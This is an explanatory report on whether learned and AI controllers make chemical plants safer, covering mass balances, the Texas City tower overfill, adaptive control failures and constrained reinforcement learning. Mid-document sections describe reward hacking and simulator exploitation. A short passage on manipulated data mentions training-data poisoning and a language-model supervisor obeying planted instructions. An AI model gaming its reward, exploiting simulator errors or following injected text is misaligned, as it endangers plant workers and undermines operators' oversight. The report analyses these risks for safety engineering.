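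The balance shows that something is wrong, but not what. The 60 tonnes may be in the vessel and the level sensor may have stuck. They may never have arrived, because a flow meter is wrong, or they may have leaked out. More measurements narrow down the cause. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the vessel responds to the weight of liquid above it, and a second meter on the outlet checks the first.

| What is wrong | Bottom pressure | Second outlet meter |
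|---|---|---|
| Level sensor stuck | Rises | 80 t/h |
| Outlet meter reads too low | Steady | 100 t/h |
| Inlet meter reads too high | Steady | 80 t/h |
| Vessel leaks | Steady | 80 t/h |

A leak and a bad inlet meter still look identical, so someone has to check the inlet or look for a puddle. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis. Neve describes a case in which an AI recommended replacing a thermocouple (a temperature sensor) when the real fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still faulty, and a furnace fire followed.

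Meter accuracy also limits what a balance can detect. If each meter can be off by 2 percent, their combined error can reach 3.6 tonnes an hour, or about 11 tonnes in three hours. That cannot explain 60 missing tonnes, but it could hide a leak of 3 tonnes an hour. Waiting longer does not help much, because a constant meter error accumulates just as a leak does.

### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an overfilled tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, released flammable liquid that evaporated and exploded. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180 others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

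The tower was 52 metres tall and separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A crew was restarting it after a month of maintenance. The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, and the written procedure called for filling to the middle of that span. Crews usually filled it higher, because losing the liquid at the bottom could damage a furnace. The night shift stopped filling when the transmitter read 99 percent. An alarm set at 72 percent had sounded at 3:09 a.m., and it stayed on until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78 percent but never did. The glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years.

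The day shift resumed filling shortly before 10 a.m. After a misunderstanding about where the product should go, the operator kept the outlet valve closed. Feed entered at 20,000 barrels a day. A flow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but with the valve shut, the investigators concluded that there was probably no flow. The control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

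| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift stops filling | 99% (2.7 m) | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the liquid was getting hotter and less dense. The transmitter worked by buoyancy, weighing a body that hung in the liquid. Once the liquid covered that body completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged transmitter would read 100 percent in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The hydrocarbons at the base of the tower had heated to about 150°C, where their density was about 0.55 times that of water, giving a reading of about 78 percent (0.55 ÷ 0.705). Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower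 held a different fluid.

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose. The crew thought overheating was the cause, so they vented some gas, reduced the heat and started to open the outlet valve. Liquid finally began to leave the overfull tower at 12:59. It was hot and passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower expanded and approached boiling. By 1:04, more liquid was leaving than entering, but the level was still rising. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to the relief valves. They opened, as they should have, and sent it to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The operators cut the fuel to the furnace seconds before the explosion but, according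 to the control system's data, nobody stopped the feed.

### Would an AI have prevented it?

Neve argues that a modern AI model monitoring balances in real time could have detected the mismatch and prevented the disaster "at minimal cost". The meter readings support the claim about detection well. Even with the false outflow, they showed 15,900 barrels a day more entering than leaving, or about 660 an hour. At that rate, more than 1,600 barrels had accumulated between 10:10 and the first pressure rise at 12:41, while the displayed level fell. A checking program would have had to allow for liquid filling empty pipes and heat exchangers, which is normal in a startup, but these hold a limited amount and the night shift had already filled them.

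This needs only subtraction, however, not AI. A tower had overfilled in much the same way at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. HSE's 1997 report on that accident recommended displays with an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the balance. That was eight years before the Texas City explosion, after which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended balance displays to BP.

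Some kinds of AI could have done worse than subtracting the flow out of the tower from the flow in. In 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, the level had risen beyond the transmitter's range. A model trained on those records to flag anything unusual could have learned, as the crews had, that a reading of 97 percent is normal at startup. A balance based on physics does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on what happened in earlier startups.

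A warning prevents an accident only if someone or something acts on it. An alarm had already been on for ten hours, and the day before the accident, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time before startup. One more message on a screen might not have stopped the feed, although "1,600 barrels unaccounted for" would have been far more informative than a high-level alarm that came on at almost every startup. The claim of "minimal cost" also leaves out the cost of maintaining the meters, on which the AI would depend as much as the operator did.

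An automatic shutoff would have been more reliable. The investigators concluded that automatic controls triggered by a high level "would have prevented the unsafe level". Even the badly calibrated transmitter could have triggered the shutoff, since its reading stayed above 72 percent from 3:09 a.m. onwards. A trip set at 72 percent would have stopped the feed with the liquid less than 3 metres deep. But the crews would have had a reason to bypass it, since they regularly filled past that mark to protect the furnace. The plant needed a level that crews could control during startup, as well as a device to enforce the limit.

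Adding more sensors of the same kind gives little protection against an error they all share. Plants often install three and act on the middle reading, which works when only one fails. Three transmitters calibrated from the same 1975 data sheet would have shown the same error all morning. A pressure gauge at the base would have been a better addition, because it works on a different principle and can measure levels above 2.7 metres.

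### What changes over a plant's life

The Texas City transmitter was calibrated for a process that no longer existed. Models and control rules also go out of date, and for more reasons than a transmitter's calibration does.

Feed can change within hours, as when a refinery switches from one crude oil to another. Weather changes over days and seasons, as it did at Yokkaichi. Catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions, lose activity over months or years. Deposits gradually coat pipes and heat exchangers, a process called fouling. Repairs change the plant overnight. Even recalibrating a sensor can matter to a learned controller. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor recalibration, signal noise and production tolerances as reasons to expect slight differences between training and use.

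Suppose opening a steam valve by 1 percentage point warms the product by 2°C when a heat exchanger is clean, but by only 1°C once it has fouled. The PID loop now corrects each error half as strongly as before, so an engineer doubles the gain K. When a maintenance crew later cleans the exchanger, the loop reacts twice as strongly as intended and may start to oscillate.

Gain scheduling is the most conservative way to keep up with such changes. Engineers work out several sets of tuning numbers in advance, and the controller picks one according to a measured quantity such as the flow through the exchanger. Engineers can test every set before using it. The method handles only changes they foresaw and can measure, and often no sensor measures fouling directly.

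An adaptive controller works out the change itself from operating data. A common design, the self-tuning regulator, repeatedly fits a simple model of the process to recent measurements, then computes the controller settings that would be right if that model were exact. In the example, it would detect that the valve had become less effective, raise K, and lower it again after the cleaning.

In periodic retraining, new data changes the controller only through engineers, who collect recent records, fit a new version, test it and install it. Yokogawa's staff did this at Yokkaichi in April 2022. Retraining suits a catalyst that declines over a year, but it is too slow when a plant switches to a different crude oil in the afternoon.

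Engineers can also try to make adaptation unnecessary by training one policy on many simulated versions of the plant, with different feeds, temperatures and amounts of fouling, and then freezing it. If the policy receives only the current readings, it tends to perform acceptably in all these conditions but seldom optimally. If it also receives recent history, it can respond differently to a fouled exchanger and a clean one, because the same valve move will have produced different readings. Its parameters never change, so engineers can test the exact version that will run, but the policy may perform poorly in conditions they did not simulate.

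Researchers combine these approaches. Bloor and colleagues describe a method that trains an agent on many different simulated processes so that it can quickly tune PID controllers on a new one. Another method, for batch bioprocesses, trains the policy on an approximate model and then continues training it on the actual process. A third keeps MPC as the controller and uses reinforcement learning to update the parameters of its model as a catalyst loses activity. This is attractive for safety because the optimiser still applies the limits, although it applies them to forecasts that are only as good as the updated model.

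### Why adapting is itself risky

An adaptive controller has to learn from the data that the plant happens to produce, and a steady plant produces very little. Suppose the truth has the form

output = b × input + d

and the input has always been 2 and the output always 10. Then b = 5 with d = 0 fits perfectly, and so does b = 3 with d = 4. A thousand more hours of the same data would not help to choose between them.

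Now the operators raise the target to 12. A controller that has settled on b = 3 and d = 4 calculates an input of (12 − 4) ÷ 3 = 2.67. If b is really 5 and d is 0, the output is 13.3. The controller now has a second data point and can work out the right values. But if the plant trips at 13, it will do so before the controller can correct the input.

The remedy is to vary the input. At an input of 2.1, the output would be 10.5 if b is 5 and 10.3 if b is 3, so a small test move separates the two possibilities before the large move depends on them. Engineers say that an input is persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough, in every stretch of time of some fixed length, to determine all the unknown numbers. In symbols, there must be a window of N steps and a positive number α such that, wherever the window starts,

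Σ φφᵀ ≥ α I

where φ is the list of quantities that multiply the unknowns, here (input, 1), and I is the identity matrix. With the input fixed at 2, the sum is N times a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). One row is double the other, so the matrix has no information in one direction, and no positive α exists. That direction is the one in which b falls by 1 while d rises by 2, which is why the two candidate answers are indistinguishable.

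Noise raises the price. If random measurement errors have a typical size σ, and the input varies around its average by a typical amount s, the uncertainty in b after N measurements is about

σ ÷ (s × √N)

With σ at 0.5, s at 0.1 and 100 measurements, b is uncertain by about 0.5, which is small enough to tell 5 from 3. With s at 0.02 the uncertainty is 2.5, and the estimate is useless. The better a controller holds everything steady, the less can be learned from its data about the process. So somebody has to disturb the process on purpose to keep the model accurate, even though this lowers quality or uses more energy. Periodic retraining on plant records has the same problem, but engineers at least have a chance to notice it before they install the retrained model.

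In theory, a controller could weigh what it would learn from each test move against how much the move would disturb the process. In *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe this approach, called dual control, as "directing as well as investigating", and they find it conceptually very interesting but unfortunately very complicated. The controller has to plan with a probability distribution over the possible states and parameters, whereas an ordinary controller uses a single best estimate.

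### Drift, bursts and later remedies

An adaptive controller that runs for months without enough variation in its data often shows no problem at first. The output stays on target while noise slowly pushes the estimates along the direction that the data do not constrain. Eventually the settings based on those estimates make the loop unstable, and the output swings violently. The swings supply the missing variation, so the estimates recover and the plant becomes quiet until the cycle repeats. Engineers call this bursting. A trial before the plant goes into service can miss the fault, because the drift begins while the plant is running calmly.

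Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, used a simple scenario to show that bursting can occur in a wide class of adaptive algorithms. He also derived a limit on how good their worst-case performance can be when excitation is insufficient and small perturbations are present.

The MIT rule, an adaptive control method from the 1950s, adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error. It can work well with small signals and become unstable with larger ones. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that better algorithms were stable, but only by assuming a limit on the plant's complexity. Real plants also have small delays and fast dynamics that simple models leave out. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT simulated standard adaptive algorithms on a plant with a little of this neglected behaviour, and the control loops became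 unstable.

This can happen because many algorithms change the feedback gain in proportion to error × output. Suppose the output is on target except for a small ripple that the controller cannot remove. The ripple appears in both the error and the output, so their product contains the ripple squared, which is never negative. A sine-wave ripple between −0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.125 on average. The gain therefore keeps climbing, even though the plant has not changed, until it sets off the fast dynamics that the model left out.

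Anderson (2005) reviews these episodes in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* and writes that Rohrs' counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". Anderson is more hopeful, but argues that engineers need explanations of the failures, and remedies, before they can have confidence in the technology. Several remedies are now standard. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, so a small ripple no longer moves the gain. Leakage continually pulls the parameters towards safe starting values. Projection keeps them within bounds that engineers set in advance. Each remedy gives up some accuracy and depends on somebody knowing roughly how large the noise is or where the true values lie.

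Anderson also points out that a model fitted while one controller is running may be accurate enough for that controller but badly wrong for a more aggressive one. A controller can therefore fit its data well, use the fit to calculate a change that looks like an improvement, and become unstable when it adopts that change. In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers propose limiting each adjustment according to a measure of how differently two systems behave under feedback. FKDPP's penalty on large policy changes is a similar precaution.

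Multiple model adaptive control is more cautious still. Engineers prepare a set of models, for example one for a clean heat exchanger and others for various degrees of fouling, and design a controller for each. The system switches to the controller whose model best matches recent data. Each controller is fixed, so engineers can test it, but they still have to make sure that switching is safe and that the models cover the real plant's behavior.

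Anderson and Gevers identify two other problems that none of this removes. When the plant is unknown, a controller may be pursuing an impractical target and have no way to detect this. Signals can also become extremely large before the estimates converge, so a proof that an algorithm eventually settles down does not guarantee that pressure will stay below the fixed setting of a plant's relief valve.

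Sensor faults make adaptation even more dangerous, because a fault can look like a change in the plant. At Texas City, the displayed level fell for three hours while feed poured in. A model fitted to those data would have wrongly predicted that more feed lowers the level. An adaptive controller using that model to hold the displayed level at 50 percent would have added more feed, because the display was far above that target. Projection could have prevented this by forcing the estimated effect of feed on level to stay positive, since adding liquid to a closed vessel cannot lower its level. A mass balance could have prevented it earlier by suspending adaptation as soon as the inflow, outflow and displayed level disagreed.

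## How can a learned controller cause an accident?

A faulty sensor can cause any controller to make errors. A learned controller can also cause trouble when every sensor works, most simply by doing exactly what it is rewarded for.

### The price of a violation

Suppose a reactor makes more product the closer it runs to its pressure limit, and its controller is trained with a reward of 1 unit for each hour near the limit. In each of those hours there is a 0.1 percent chance that a disturbance pushes the pressure over the limit, and the engineers have set the penalty for that at 500 units. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units an hour, half the reward. Training therefore produces a policy that runs near the limit and, since a year has 8,760 hours, violates it about nine times a year. These violations happen without any malfunction, because the penalty the engineers set is too small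 to outweigh the reward.

The plant's other defences would stop most of these excursions, but they would have to work far more often. This policy causes an excursion every 1,000 hours, which is a hundred times the lowest failure rate that HSE lets anyone claim for an ordinary control system. At that rate, an excursion would get past both the operator and the safety instrumented system about once in 114 years, compared with once in 11,000 years at the lowest rate HSE accepts.

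A penalty above 1,000 units would make the policy stay away from the limit if the 0.1 percent figure is right. If the training simulator puts the chance at 0.01 percent, even a penalty of 2,000 units averages only 0.2 units an hour, and the policy still runs near the limit. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) explains more generally that a penalty is equivalent to the real limit only above a certain size, that the theory does not give engineers a suitable range, and that very large penalties can make training numerically unstable.

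A hard constraint rules out any action that would cross a limit, however much reward the action would bring. MPC can treat a maximum pressure this way. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards. But according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), engineers who use reinforcement learning mostly put limits into the reward as penalties. In the simulated reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), for example, the controller loses 1,000 points for a thermal runaway, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it. It gains a bonus of up to 10 points for each half-hour step close to the setpoints, so one runaway cancels the bonus from 50 hours of perfect control. Few plant managers would accept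 that trade-off, although the designers also add a separate filter to correct unsafe actions.

A controller that obeys hard limits can still have a reason to operate very close to them. The essay *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes a hypothetical controller that maximises the throughput of a crude oil unit. Its designers have correctly forbidden it to overheat the furnace or flood the column. Operating very close to those limits yields 1 to 2 percent more product, so the controller stays there, where a sticking valve or a slightly inaccurate instrument is enough to cause an upset. The essay adds that many advanced control systems already tend to run close to their limits.

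A reward can also leave out something its designers cared about, which can lead the policy to find an effective but unintended way to score. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a controller penalised for each high-pressure alarm could hold the pressure just below the alarm setting all day. The best-known real cases come from games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes an agent trained on a boat race that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average without needing to finish the race, even though it kept catching fire. In the board game Diplomacy, an expert found that trained agents took risks that experienced players avoid. Training for the highest average score uses up the margin that people tend to keep against bad outcomes.

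The way a simulated run ends can create another loophole. Suppose the reward consists mainly of costs, such as 2 units an hour for steam, and a 100-hour run stops if the plant trips. A trip in the first hour then avoids nearly 200 units of cost, so a trip penalty of 100 would not discourage it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) derives a similar effect for robots, where a violation that is likely to end the run also reduces the robot's other penalties.

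All of this evidence comes from arithmetic, simulations and games, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not how often engineers who write rewards for plants fail to catch it.

### Errors that look like opportunities

Even with the right reward, a controller can wrongly estimate how much an action will earn. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. If a hundred actions are each worth 10 points and the estimates are typically off by 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 12.5. The errors are usually largest for actions that are rare in the training data, so the controller tends to favour those actions. The controller therefore partly causes distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use.

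*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated polymerisation reactor. A model was trained on records of 100 simulated start-ups under conventional control, in which the coolant always stayed between 67 and 71°C. The allowed range was 7 to 127°C, so the records covered less than 4 percent of it. On five start-ups kept out of the training, the model explained about 98 percent of the variation in the results. Yet 13 of 15 start-ups failed when the controller chose the action with the highest predicted value, while none failed when it first subtracted three times the model's uncertainty from each prediction.

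That is strong evidence that accuracy on familiar data does not make a controller safe. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because the 15 runs varied the trained model and the measurement noise but not the reactor.

Policies trained in a simulator can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the simulated coolant valve responds at once, while the real one takes two minutes. Running the reactor very hot is safe in the simulator because a burst of coolant always arrives in time, and training will produce a policy that relies on this. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation. They explain that good average accuracy does not prevent it, because a simulator can be right about 99 percent of what happens but wrong about a single step, and a policy can learn to go through that step repeatedly.

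Optimisers that use a learned process model have the same weakness. *Data-driven decision-focused surrogate modeling* (2023) reports that it is easy to find cases where a highly accurate model still leads to a very different optimum. In an engine design problem in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), the supposed best solution lay in a region with no training data.

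The best evidence from real equipment comes from a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller for the factory's heating network, which has two gas-fired generators, a boiler and heat storage. Engineers trained the controller in a simulator calibrated with factory data. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by at most 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas.

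| Measure | Simulation, fixed rules | Simulation, learned | Factory, fixed rules | Factory, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned controller did better than the fixed rules on all four measures, though it switched the generators on and off more often. In the factory it did worse on three of the four, and its shortfall in temperature was three times that of the rules. The factory trials lasted only three days each and began from different conditions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also cannot show whether the policy exploited the simulator's errors or only performed worse because of them. Nothing dangerous happened during the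 trials. The network stayed stable, and the fixed rules would have taken over automatically if the temperature in the buffer tank had left its permitted range.

### A plant that moves away from its model

A controller that matches its plant on the first day may no longer do so two years later. CISA and its partner agencies list this drift as a risk of AI in operational technology and say it could reduce safety.

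Feedback can hide a gradual change in the plant for a long time. For example, a reactor might release 900 kilowatts of heat at the temperature the policy has settled on, with a cooling jacket that can remove 1,000 when clean. As deposits slowly reduce the jacket's capacity, the controller keeps the temperature on target for months by opening the coolant valve further. By the time the capacity falls below 900, the valve is fully open. The temperature then rises, the hotter reaction releases more heat, and the reactor runs away. A PID loop at the same setpoint would also run out of cooling, but a learned controller adds a danger because it may have chosen the temperature itself, using a model of a clean jacket.

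Developers plan for drift. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system for thermal power stations that is designed to allow retraining every few months and that advises operators rather than controlling the equipment directly. But retraining is laborious. Lademann and colleagues note that a new component, or even a new electricity tariff, may require engineers to revise the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings. A company under pressure to keep its plant running has a reason to put this off. There is solid evidence that plants drift, but the claim that drift can lead a learned controller to cause an accident rests on reasoning and official warnings.

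### Trying things out on a live plant

A reinforcement learning controller finds good actions by trying ones that may be bad. A controller that acts every two seconds, like the one Takami and colleagues tested on water tanks, takes 43,200 actions a day. If it chose just 1 percent of them at random, that would be 432 a day. The worst outcome on a training rig is spilled water, but in a reactor close to runaway, a few wrong coolant adjustments in a row could trigger the runaway.

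*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) notes that a policy starting from random behaviour would need a prohibitive amount of data from an industrial plant, and recommends training it first in a process model or by imitating an existing controller. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* says that running half-trained agents on production plants is infeasible for safety and economic reasons. The Yokkaichi project also trained its controller in a simulator first.

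Training on the real plant becomes tempting again when the simulator proves inaccurate, because the simulator's errors can only be corrected there. The 2020 paper proposes further training on the plant after deployment. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023), which concerns a system that turns waste heat into power, warns that a large mismatch between model and plant can lead to unsafe behaviour, and proposes continued training on the actual system. A pre-trained policy makes fewer wild moves than a random one, but it still has to try unfamiliar actions to learn. When the simulator is less accurate, the controller needs more of this training, and engineers are less able to use the simulator to judge which actions are safe.

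### Stable alone, unstable together

Two controllers can each pass every test and still fail when they run together. For example, suppose a furnace has two zones, each with its own burner and controller. Opening either burner by 1 point warms its own zone by 1°C and the neighbouring zone by 0.8°C. Once a minute, each controller opens its burner by 1.2 points for every degree its zone is too cold.

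With one controller running and the other burner fixed, a zone that is 10°C too cold becomes 2°C too hot, then 0.4°C too cold, and soon settles. Now let both run, with both zones 10°C too cold. Each zone gains 12°C from its own burner and 9.6°C from the other, so it ends up 11.6°C too hot. A minute later it is about 13.5°C too cold. When both zones start with the same error,

new error = [ 1 − k × (1 + a) ] × old error

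where k is the strength of each controller, here 1.2, and a is the effect on the neighbour, here 0.8. The bracket is −0.2 for a controller on its own (a = 0) and −1.16 for the pair, so the swings grow by 16 percent a minute until a burner reaches its limit or something trips.

Process engineers know this problem from conventional loops and usually fix it by lowering k, but a neural network has no single k to lower. If engineers trained each network in a simulator that held the other burner steady, the interaction would first occur when both networks went live. A learned controller can also interact this way with conventional control logic. Lademann and colleagues observe that manufacturers often do not disclose how the local control logic in their equipment works, so a simulator may contain a wrong guess about it.

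Controllers that continue to learn make the problem worse, because each one changes the conditions the others are adapting to. *AI Finds A Way* describes this in repeated games, where independently trained agents ended up constantly betraying each other although both would have done better by cooperating. The case that this could happen in plants therefore rests on control theory and analogy. Aramco's gas plant at Fadhili, where several learned agents share one process, would be a good place to look for real data, but the early figures from there cover amine, steam and electricity rather than interactions between the agents.

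### When nobody can tell what is wrong

A controller can also contribute to an accident by slowing down the people trying to stop it. During an upset, an operator has to work out whether the controller is counteracting the problem or causing it. With a PID loop, a coolant valve that creeps towards fully open suggests fouling. A learned policy that moves 13 valves at once may spread that symptom across all of them, which makes the fault harder to identify.

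The learned controller in Darmstadt kept the heat storage permanently active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second generator. This was normal behaviour that helped to keep the network stable, but an operator used to the fixed rules could easily have taken it for a fault. Mistaking a fault for normal behaviour is more dangerous. After the staff at Yokkaichi had learned that the AI's odd moves were usually good, they had less reason to phone about a bad one. CISA warns that hard-to-explain AI can complicate troubleshooting and lengthen recovery.

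Accidents with conventional automation make it plausible that a learned controller could cause one. Of the 30 US chemical accidents that Wen and colleagues studied, 13 percent involved mode confusion, where people misunderstood what the automation was doing or who was in control. In 2008, an explosion occurred at a Bayer CropScience plant during a restart with a completely new computer control system. Workers had not been adequately trained on it, though there were other significant lapses, according to ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion*. According to ARIA (2015), the French database of industrial accidents, automation leaves fewer problems but potentially more serious ones, because they arise between people and machines.

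### Manipulated data

Someone who tampers with live sensor readings can mislead any controller, including a PID loop. An attacker can also alter a learned controller's training data so that it learns the wrong response long before it goes into service, or could replace the trained model. A language-model supervisor may also follow instructions planted in the text it reads. CISA warns that such manipulation could bypass safety measures, and that gathering a plant's data in one place for training gives attackers material for planning a more precise attack. These are warnings from security agencies, not findings from an accident at a plant.

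### What the accident record contains

Investigators do not appear to have publicly attributed any accident at a process plant to a learned controller. Wen and colleagues examined 30 US investigations published between 2017 and 2025, and none involved AI. General web and news searches also find no case, though they could miss one recorded only in a specialised database of AI incidents.

Recent investigations describe much more familiar causes. In June 2025, inadvertently opened valves at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, let flammable gas flow back into a furnace, where it exploded and did $95 million of damage (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). Two months later, workers at the Clairton Coke Works near Pittsburgh were flushing a gas valve with pressurised water when it ruptured, and the explosion killed two people. Raby (2026) writes in *Federal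 safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast* that the valve was more than 70 years old and made of brittle cast iron, and that the company had no procedure for the job. An explosion at a Dow plant in Louisiana began with work lights left inside a drum, according to Firehouse's *Plant Blast in Plaquemine, LA, 'Should Have Never Happened,' Feds Rule*. CSB's *Incident Reports Volume 4* (2026) traces a fire at an Eastman gasifier to a cracked weld on a pipe support.

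Learned controllers are not a leading cause of chemical accidents today, but too few are running to show whether they are safe. The closed-loop systems at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili have run for roughly 12 years in total. Even if none of them has had an accident, the true rate could be as high as one accident every four years per unit, which would be unacceptable. At that rate, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 12 years without an accident. Supporting a claim of one accident in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of accident-free operation.

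Reporting rules limit the public record further. US companies notify the CSB under a rule about accidental releases, as Chemical Processing's *CSB Investigates Hazardous Releases at Dow, Honeywell Performance Materials Plants* explains. If a learned controller makes a dangerous move and a trip stops the process before anything escapes, there is no release to report, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

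Even if an accident did happen, it might not be attributed to the controller. If a policy ran a column close to its limit for a year and a relief valve eventually stuck, investigators might blame only the valve. To find out whether the controller had contributed, they would have to compare how often the valve had opened before and after the controller was installed. Counts of alarms and trips from the same two periods would reveal this kind of harm much earlier than a list of explosions.

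## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

A penalty in the reward protects a plant only if engineers set it high enough and train the controller in an accurate simulator. Engineers can also add restrictions that apply regardless of what the controller has learned. The simplest is a fixed limit on its output.

Schöning and colleagues describe a design in which a conventional controller computes the valve opening and a neural network may correct it by no more than a set amount. If the conventional controller computes 40 percent and the allowance is 5 points, the valve stays between 35 and 45 percent whatever the network outputs. Engineers can test the process across that narrow band. They can also limit the rate of change. At 1 point a minute, a mistaken move of 10 points takes ten minutes, which gives an operator some time to notice it. The AI at Yokkaichi is also restricted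 by fixed rules outside it.

Such limits apply only to the valve, though, and whether a valve setting is safe depends on the state of the process. An opening of 45 percent may be harmless when the tank downstream is half empty but make it overflow when it is nearly full. Engineers could narrow the band until every setting in it is safe even in the worst conditions, but then the network could hardly improve anything the rest of the time.

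### Learning only the settings

Another approach leaves the valves to ordinary PID loops and lets the learned policy choose only their settings. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, tested this on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Operators run such reactors by a recipe, a list of steps such as raising the feed at a certain rate until the contents reach a certain mass. The test recipe had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including temperature setpoints and controller gains. The policy chose these numbers, and the recipe and its PID loops then controlled the reactor.

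For comparison, Brandner and Lucia trained 288 agents to control the same reactor directly. Only 58 of them completed all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke a limit in fewer than 5 percent of the recorded states. The best one broke limits in 1.54 percent of states and was slower than a hand-tuned recipe. The three policies that chose recipe settings broke no limits, and their batches finished on average more than an hour sooner than with the hand-tuned recipe.

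This striking difference makes sense because even an untrained policy starts with a recipe that roughly works. But 50 batches without a violation cannot rule out rare ones. A policy that broke a limit in one batch out of 20 would still have about an 8 percent chance of completing all 50 without a violation. The method also assumes that every permitted combination of settings is safe. With 14 settings and ten values for each, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, so experts can test only a few and must rely on their understanding of the recipe for the rest. Schöning and colleagues' advice against retuning controllers during operation also applies, since the policy chooses new gains in each phase. Engineers could avoid that problem by fixing the settings before the run, but the controller would then be less flexible.

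### Training with a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores, one for performance and one for violations. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest operating cost whose violations stay within an allowance. A common method combines the scores:

total cost = operating cost + λ × (violations − allowance)

The algorithm raises the penalty weight λ while the policy exceeds the allowance and lowers λ when the policy is below it, so engineers do not have to guess how large the penalty should be.

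However, the allowance is an average. If it permits one minute above the pressure limit per day, a policy can meet it over a year by staying within the limit for 364 days and exceeding it for six hours on the remaining day. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety, as opposed to the hard safety that process plants usually need, where the limit holds at every step.

Some researchers instead require the limit to hold with a high probability at each step. At 99.9 percent, a controller that acts once a minute could still break the limit about 526 times a year, because it takes 525,600 steps. To get closer to never breaking the limit, they train the controller against a stricter one, for example 9.5 bar instead of 10, and widen the gap where the model of the process is uncertain.

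A proof of zero violations may also not cover the start of training. The 2026 paper *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability, an algorithm runs only safe policies after an initial phase in which it estimates how the system behaves. Any policy it runs during that phase may be unsafe. Engineers would have to complete the phase in a simulator, and the guarantee would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

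In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) avoid random initial behaviour by building a network whose first outputs exactly match those of a conventional linear model predictive controller. Extra layers give the network room to learn, but their random weights come in pairs of opposite sign, so they cancel out at first. In a simulated reactor with safety limits, this controller did much better than a standard learning algorithm. However, the initial guarantee applies only to a linear approximation of the reactor, and it no longer covers the network once training changes the weights.

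### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the process. Engineers originally proposed the design for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller need not do the same job as the high-performance one. It can sacrifice efficiency and only keep the process stable. The fixed rules that could take over the heating network in Darmstadt served as its safe controller.

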